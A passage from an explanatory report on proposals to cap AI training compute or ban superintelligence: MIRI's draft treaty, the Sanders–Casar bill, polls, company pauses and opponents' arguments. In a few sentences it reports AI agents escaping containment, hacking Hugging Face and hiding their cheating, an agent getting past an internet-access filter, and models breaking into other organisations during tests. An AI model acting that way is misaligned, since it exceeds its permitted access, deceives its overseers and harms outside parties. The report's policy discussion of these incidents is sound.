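This explains why a leader who feared superintelligence might sign, but not how leaders would come to fear it. A forum commenter asked why the United States wouldn't accuse China of trying to slow it down if China proposed the deal, and what superpower would give up power it could never take back. A member of MIRI's team answered that the draft assumes leaders who are already worried. A country would then choose between joining, with access to chips, and staying out, with few chips and the risk of sabotage. That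 gives most countries a strong incentive to join, but the incentive is much weaker for the United States, which would lead the effort to restrict everyone else's chips.

One critic of Yudkowsky and Soares's book thought a treaty could not do what they ask of it, and that a plan adequate to the danger they describe would need something like a world government. The draft by Scher and colleagues relies on two governments with a common fear to do most of what a world government would. It depends on that fear lasting for decades and through every change of leadership.

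The draft would also give governments new powers to track researchers' jobs, monitor data centres and punish the sharing of some ideas. Scher and colleagues accept that rulers could abuse these powers, but think the present course is more dangerous. They argue that if a company built a superintelligence that obeyed it, one to ten people might control the most powerful technology in history. They also note that the American government already conducts extensive surveillance and restricts nuclear research. Narrow legal powers, openness and control by several countries could reduce the risk of abuse.

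The comparison favours the agreement if superintelligence is a few years away. If it is fifty years away, governments would have used the new powers for decades to prevent something that nobody could yet build. The draft also leaves the safeguards mostly to national law, which would do little to protect a researcher in a country without independent courts.

Critics of the research ban, including supporters of Plan A, also think it would slow safety research. One commenter replied that a team that lacked compute could apply to the international body for more. The draft also allows exemptions for safety evaluations. The commenter preferred a halt with a few exceptions to a system built around granting exceptions. Scher and colleagues would rather accept the delay than rely on stronger models.

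Finally, methods might eventually need so little compute that the limits stop working. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* explains how the team chose its limits. A commenter on the post thought that 10^20 FLOP, which one H100 can perform in about 27 hours, might be enough to build superintelligence. Since nobody could enforce a limit that low, the commenter wanted a plan that didn't need one.

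Another commenter thought a limit of sixteen chips was too strict, because sixteen chips at half capacity would need almost 2,000 years to perform the 5 × 10^26 FLOP of the largest known training run. The commenter proposed sixty-four, which would take about fifty years even if training methods became ten times more efficient. But if efficiency triples every year, it improves tenfold in about two years, so the higher limit would be safe for fifty years only if the research ban worked almost perfectly.

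Scher and colleagues admit that their proposal relies on AI continuing to need a great deal of compute. If a different approach to AI succeeded with few chips, governments would have to rewrite the agreement and would find it much harder to enforce. Scher and colleagues think the agreement would probably be enough if governments acted soon, and that the situation could get worse if governments waited.

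### Whether the draft would still be enough

In November 2025, Scher and colleagues wrote that their proposal would be technically sufficient to prevent superintelligence "if implemented today". The sentence was still in the abstract when the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI published the paper in its conference proceedings on 15 July 2026. The claim had changed by then because "today" meant a later date, and the draft lets people keep using whatever models exist on the day it takes effect.

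The claim depends on those models being too weak to do much harmful research. Scher and colleagues judged in August 2025 that existing models "don't obviously seem capable enough" for their use to bring superintelligence much closer. They warned that once a model could automate a large part of AI development, governments would need more invasive controls, covering how people used it as well as how they trained new models.

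Models have since become much stronger. Astra was trained with nearly a thousand times the compute the draft allows, models can complete much longer cyber tasks alone, and AI companies rely on their newest models for a growing share of their own research. Under an agreement signed in late 2026, these models could keep running in monitored data centres. Slow cables would prevent the chips from training a successor, but a model could still work out a better training method. Inspectors would have to read its conversations to find out whether it was doing so.

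The cap itself is also looser. With threefold yearly gains, a run at 10^24 FLOP in November 2026 would achieve what took 3 × 10^24 FLOP a year earlier. That is roughly the training compute of DeepSeek-V3, a leading model when the draft appeared. With tenfold gains, Ho's best guess, it would achieve what took 10^25 FLOP. Scher and colleagues expected this and chose a low limit partly to leave room for it, so the loosening alone doesn't defeat the plan.

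The greater weakness is that the draft has only tentative provisions for monitoring how people use existing models. With 2026 models in use, the claim that the November 2025 text is sufficient is much harder to defend. Still, nobody has shown that these models could reach superintelligence without the large training runs that the draft would stop, and the ban would still block the industry's main way of building stronger ones. The simplest fix would be to switch off the strongest models or restrict them to supervised work, but that would end much of the everyday use of AI that the draft tries to preserve.

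## How governments, companies and the public responded

No government has adopted a compute cap. The closest lawmakers appear to have come is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, a US bill that would temporarily halt work on models trained with 10^25 FLOP or more. Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, announced it on 3 September 2026 and introduced it on 23 September. After the announcement, Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) said it was unclear how much support the bill would get, but suggested that Sanders saw an audience for much more aggressive AI policy.

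### The Sanders–Casar bill

The bill proposed by Sanders and Casar would permanently ban superintelligence, which it defines by what a system can do, but would only pause advanced AI, which it defines by training compute. Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, reports that the pause would start at once and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Any company that built or sold advanced AI would then need a charter from the department. According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), companies would also have to submit plans before development and get approval before releasing a model to the public. Violators could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies could face what the sponsors call a "corporate death penalty".

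The pause's limit of 10^25 FLOP would stop all frontier training in the United States, since GPT-6 Astra took nearly a hundred times as much. Many smaller training runs would still be legal. If training methods have become three times as efficient each year since OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, a run just under the limit in September 2026 would be equivalent to about 4.7 × 10^26 FLOP with the methods of that time, more than twenty times what GPT-4 used. Casar was therefore right to tell reporters that the bill would not pause all AI systems. But the limit is fixed, so if the pause lasted for years and methods kept improving, developers could train increasingly capable models without exceeding it.

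The length of the pause would depend mainly on the president, who would nominate the department's leaders. A president who disliked the pause could quickly fill the posts with people who favoured light rules. One who neglected the department would prolong the pause, because the limit stays in place if nobody acts. Without action, the cap loosens under Miotti and Wasil's treaty and the limit expires under Finke's, so the bill has the safer default for anyone who fears superintelligence.

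Sanders and Casar did not give a compute figure at first. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, their summary of the 3 September version, proposed to pause "advanced AI development", and a widely read post on X claimed that all AI development in the United States would stop. The sponsors also changed their definition of superintelligence. The earlier one covered any system that could match people "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or could easily be modified to do so, which might have included models already on sale. The later one, reprinted in the Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, covers systems that exceed human performance across most domains or are capable of destroying or disempowering humanity.

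Casar also highlighted a ban on systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", such as the capacity to deceive people, to modify their own functions or to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Stan describes self-modification only as a warning sign for the department to watch for. The difference matters because the ban may already cover existing models. In July 2026, more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and Axios reports that they tried to hide their cheating. If deception alone triggers the ban, it would probably cover more systems than the compute figure does.

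### The bill's prospects

*Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), an Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times, described the bill as unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. It also quoted employees of AI companies who supported the bill. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong" and that people shouldn't play such games. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind who was speaking for himself, thought the present course would most likely end in an existential catastrophe.

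Democrats then won both chambers in November. Landes reports in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* that Representative Yassamin Ansari of Arizona responded by calling for a pause, regulation and a permanent ban on superintelligence. The two versions of the bill, S. 5493 and H.R. 10538, were still in committee. Bills lapse when a Congress ends, so Sanders and Casar would have to reintroduce them in January 2027.

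The new Congress would still struggle to enact anything like it. Rob Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, counts at least 250 Democrats in the House and 56 in the Senate. He writes in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that an AI bill could probably get the 60 votes needed to overcome a Senate filibuster. But overriding a presidential veto takes 67 senators and 290 representatives, so even a united Democratic party would need 11 Republican senators and about 40 Republican representatives. Wiblin expects any bill that could win that many votes to be too weak to be of much use.

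He sees more hope in narrower measures, including one that resembles a conditional pause. Nobody in Congress likes the possibility that Chinese intelligence can steal model weights from American companies, so a law could require companies to fix their security before training more powerful models. Congress could pass it without agreeing on whether superintelligence is dangerous. The restriction would end once the companies were secure, which is much easier than proving that a model is safe.

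### Other legislation

Several other American bills would restrict AI without capping training compute. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would set a threshold of 10^26 operations. Developers above that threshold would have to join a Department of Energy testing programme or pay at least $1 million a day, according to Legisletter's *S. 2938*.

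In March 2026, Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a moratorium on AI data centres. The official text is on govinfo as S. 4214. A moratorium would slow the growth of the world's stock of chips, and Gan's model suggests this would make an international pause easier to sustain. But companies could still use their existing data centres for larger training runs.

The House FRONTIER Act, by Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, would let the government halt the deployment of dangerous models. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* also mentions a Senate draft on catastrophic risks by John Thune, Amy Klobuchar and Ted Cruz. Even without these bills, American export controls forced Anthropic to halt access to two of its models on 12 June 2026. The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June,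 and access resumed the next day.

In Britain, ControlAI has concentrated on persuading individual legislators. By December 2025, more than 100 had endorsed its short statement, which describes superintelligent AI as a threat to national and global security and calls for binding regulation of the most powerful AI systems. The statement has no compute figure, though ControlAI's brief for British lawmakers does. The endorsements therefore show support for regulation in general, and much less clearly for the limits ControlAI wants. No British bill with a compute cap has followed.

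### The Statement on Superintelligence

The Future of Life Institute's Statement on Superintelligence, published in October 2025, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". The statement doesn't set a compute limit or propose a body to judge whether either condition has been met.

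The short text attracted signatories who disagree on most other issues, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, Prince Harry, Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, and Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice. More than 100,000 people eventually signed. A draft with a specific compute limit would probably have lost many of them, since a limit of 10^24 FLOP would affect very different companies than a limit of 10^27.

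*Superintelligence ban*, an article on Kris Yotam's wiki, lists the usual objections to such a ban, but it is a weak source because it is copied from Wikipedia. A prohibition would be hard to define and enforce because there is no precise line between human-level AI and superintelligence. Excessive restriction could also slow science and useful automation, or push research underground. Critics of the statement could add that scientists might never reach a consensus on the safety of something nobody may build. Its supporters could answer that a prohibition should work this way when the evidence is missing.

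### What polls have asked

Along with the statement, the Future of Life Institute published a poll of 2,000 American adults, conducted between 29 September and 5 October 2025. In it, 64% thought that superhuman AI should not be developed until it is proven safe and controllable, or should never be developed. That 64% includes both people who want a permanent ban and people who would accept superintelligence after enough testing.

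A year later, the Associated Press and the research centre NORC asked Americans about the speed of AI development. In results from early October 2026, 64% answered "too fast", 27% "about right" and 8% "too slow" (quoted in josefely, 2026, *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?*). At least half of every political party, age group and gender chose "too fast". Wiblin cites another poll in which 67% thought AI was advancing too quickly and 2% too slowly.

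Wiblin also reports that four in five Americans, including almost 80% of Republicans, want the government to keep AI safety rules even if this slows development. The figure appears to come from a Gallup survey of about 3,100 adults in spring 2025. Respondents chose between developing AI as quickly as possible and keeping rules for AI safety and data security, so someone could have chosen the rules because of privacy alone.

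None of these polls asked about a limit on training compute. They show that Americans want slower development and more rules, but someone who thinks AI is moving too fast may be thinking of jobs or electricity prices. Landes makes the same point about the local votes on data centres in November 2026. About 33 restrictive measures passed out of roughly 45 on the ballot, which he attributes mostly to utility bills, noise and strain on infrastructure. Voters' reasons might not matter much to a government that wanted to limit the growth of computing power, but someone who voted against a nearby data centre might be happy to see it built in another state.

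### What company employees asked for

In late July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The letter did not ask for a pause or a compute limit, so its signatories could still disagree about whether to use these tools to slow AI.

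In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) interpreted pacing as controlling when AI above a stated level of capability is developed. Plan A, which several of them had just published, is similar but begins with an agreement between countries. They now thought it might be better to begin with American regulation and expand it. They called their proposals tentative and said they had spent less than a week on them.

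Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made a similar argument on 12 September in "We Must Pace the Frontier", an essay that called for slowing AI enough for safety work to keep up. He proposed independent evaluators inside the companies, coordination across the industry and cooperation between countries, but not a compute cap. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed and promised to match Anthropic's commitment to admit evaluators, and Elon Musk posted "Dario is right".

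### The companies' own pauses

After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI put a two-week pause on the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release, and it delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August. On 20 September, an agent in another training run got past a filter on its internet access and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI then said it would pause other training, testing and use of its most capable models wherever they had access to tools, and resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards.

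Anthropic paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks in the summer, after its models had broken into other organisations during tests. Later it delayed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Epoch AI estimates that training compute grows fivefold a year, or about 20% every six weeks.

None of these pauses depended on an amount of compute. In each case the company chose what to stop and when to start again, and outsiders could not require either. Senator Bernie Sanders's office complained in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* that the companies had earlier promised more. Meta had written that it would "stop development" and OpenAI that it would "halt further development" if they could not operate their systems safely, and Anthropic had made a similar promise in 2023. The office claimed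 that none of them had taken meaningful steps to honour these promises. That is too harsh on OpenAI, which had by then paused training for safety reasons, though it ended the pause after a few weeks on its own judgement.

### Amodei's outline for a law

On 30 November, Amodei published a second essay outlining legislation. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*, the outline includes mandatory risk assessments before companies train or internally deploy advanced models, independent tests with government power to block unsafe ones, and evaluators with "employee-like access". Companies would also have to meet safety thresholds before going further. They might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop a more advanced successor.

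The waiting period would limit the speed of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. A 60-day wait between generations would allow at most six generations a year, and a 90-day wait at most four. This would slow down an intelligence explosion in which each generation took a week. But it would not limit how much more capable each model could be than the last, and companies that now take six months per generation would lose only part of that time. A compute cap limits the gain in capability from one model to the next, so the two rules could work together.

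Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety nonprofit, thought the waiting periods were too short and said that nothing Amodei proposed would stop progress from accelerating dramatically. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project objected to judging models case by case, because neither scientists nor regulators can reliably determine what dangers a model may pose. They feared that companies would continue dangerously "with a stamp of approval". This gap in the science is also a problem for the Conditional AI Safety Treaty.

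Charlie Bullock of LawAI, which studies the law of advanced AI, agreed with much of the essay but didn't believe Anthropic would act on it. He noted that the only federal bill the company had promoted was an industry draft from October. Under that draft, the government could block a model only if it posed an imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or severe injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a loss of control. The Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to order the suspension, and no other agency could order one.

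Bullock's criticism is fair when applied to the October draft, because a requirement that harm be imminent would rule out most action against a model still in training. Amodei's outline, by contrast, would have companies assess the risks before they start training. Amodei has promised to make passing his proposals one of his top priorities, so Anthropic's position on the next strong federal bill will be better evidence of its policy views than either document.

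### The White House and China

President Trump has refused to slow AI development. He said at the United Nations on 22 September 2026 that he was "not going to stifle growth" of something that would be bigger than the Industrial Revolution, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. He added, "We will only encourage superintelligence." He also told his administration to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in government documents, because "artificial" made it sound fake. If the new term lasts, a treaty that bans superintelligence will have to define the word very carefully to make clear that it doesn't ban AI as a whole.

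The Trump administration has preferred voluntary arrangements. ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* mentions a June 2026 executive order that created a process for developers to share models with the government before release. On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which covers controls and audits but does not limit compute.

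*Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, published by Homeland Security Newswire, is by a former member of the team that negotiated binding agreements with companies for the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States. The pact's signatories "believe" that each company "should" adopt four layers of controls and audits. A government lawyer would strike those words from a binding agreement because nobody can violate them. The signatories use "will" only when they promise to meet regularly and set standards. The pact leaves the companies' commercial incentives unchanged, so it would do little to help a company that wanted to slow down but feared its rivals.

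Trump also discussed AI with Xi Jinping, who made a state visit to Washington in the same week as the UN speech. Sanders had urged Trump to agree on limits, including a ban on superintelligence, and Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, had asked for basic inspections and safety standards. On 25 September the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a continuing dialogue. These steps resemble the early stages in MIRI's appendix, where the two countries open secure lines of communication before they negotiate limits. Neither government announced a compute limit or committed to discussing one.

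| Response | Date | Limit on training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | September 2025 | None, but testing required above 10^26 operations |
| Statement on Superintelligence | October 2025 | None |
| Pacing the Frontier letter | July 2026 | None |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's pauses | Summer and autumn 2026 | None |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | September 2026 | Temporary ban from 10^25 operations |
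| White House accord | September 2026 | None |
| US–China dialogue | September 2026 | None |
| Amodei's outline for a law | November 2026 | None, but a possible wait of 60 to 90 days |

### Why opponents reject a cap or a pause

Competition with China is the reason Trump gives most often. "Whoever wins superintelligence wins," he said in September, adding that the United States was far ahead and would stay there. Amodei partly agrees. He considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". Casar acknowledged that people in the technology industry and elsewhere had objected to a compulsory American pause without an international agreement. His bill would direct the government to seek such an agreement, but the pause would start before anyone had signed it.

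Lifland and colleagues reply that an American slowdown would also slow China, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to distil and less advanced methods to steal. The argument is persuasive while Chinese developers are behind, since distillation cannot take them beyond the model they copy. It weakens as they catch up, and MIRI estimates that the nearest Chinese company is only about six months behind. By this reasoning, the United States might lose little by pausing for a few months, but a pause of years would need China's participation.

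Several company leaders have in effect accepted a pause if others pause too. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, cites Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who said in January 2026 that he would support a pause if he knew other countries and companies would also pause. In February, Amodei said he was "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down if other countries did. These statements commit the companies to little while no agreement exists, but they suggest that the industry would oppose a verifiable treaty less than it opposes a national cap. By November, Amodei was calling a pause in general undesirable, so his support may be narrower than it sounded.

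Opponents also point to the benefits that a cap would delay. Amodei writes of "great benefits" and believes that people can build AI safely, and Trump compares the technology's promise with that of the Industrial Revolution. Casar answers that his bill would leave room for medical breakthroughs. How much a cap would delay these benefits depends on whether specialised systems and models below the cap can deliver them. The treaty drafts mostly exempt narrow systems for this reason, but if scientific discoveries come mainly from general-purpose models, the exemption would preserve fewer benefits than the drafts' supporters hope.

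Some opponents fear the power a limit would give its enforcers. Trump calls international control of AI a "globalist scheme". Sanders and Casar think AI companies already have too much power, and Sanders objects to letting "a handful of Big Tech CEOs write their own rules". Their bill would give much of that power to a department under the president, which would decide who could build advanced AI. A president could use that power against a company for political reasons, and many supporters of the bill would presumably not want Trump to have it.

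Gary Marcus's opposition is more surprising, since he signed the aitreaty.org letter of 2023. He thinks a temporary pause of several years might be necessary and has long wanted an AI agency. But in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Marcus (2026) calls the bill's permanent, unilateral ban on superhuman AI too broad and "a guarantee of leaving the US behind". He also finds the definition naive, given how hard it is to measure an AI system's abilities, and worries that authoritarians could exploit it.

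Marcus adds that the bill pays too much attention to hypothetical risks, such as AI that plans to disempower humanity, and too little to the harm AI does now. The virologist Angela Rasmussen made the same complaint about bans based on hypothetical risks. The attack on Hugging Face has weakened this argument a little, because a large group of AI agents did evade their developer's control. But it didn't show that such agents could threaten humanity, and Sanders and Casar justify a permanent ban by citing much larger dangers than the attack.

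Marcus prefers Anthony Aguirre's wording, which would let developers build systems of greater combined intelligence, generality and autonomy only after demonstrating "with high assurance to a capable independent authority" that they could align, control and oversee them. Nobody can give that assurance yet, so at first Aguirre's rule might stop as much frontier work as Sanders and Casar's bill would. But a company with good enough evidence could end the halt for its own model, while the bill's ban on superintelligence would last until Congress repealed it.
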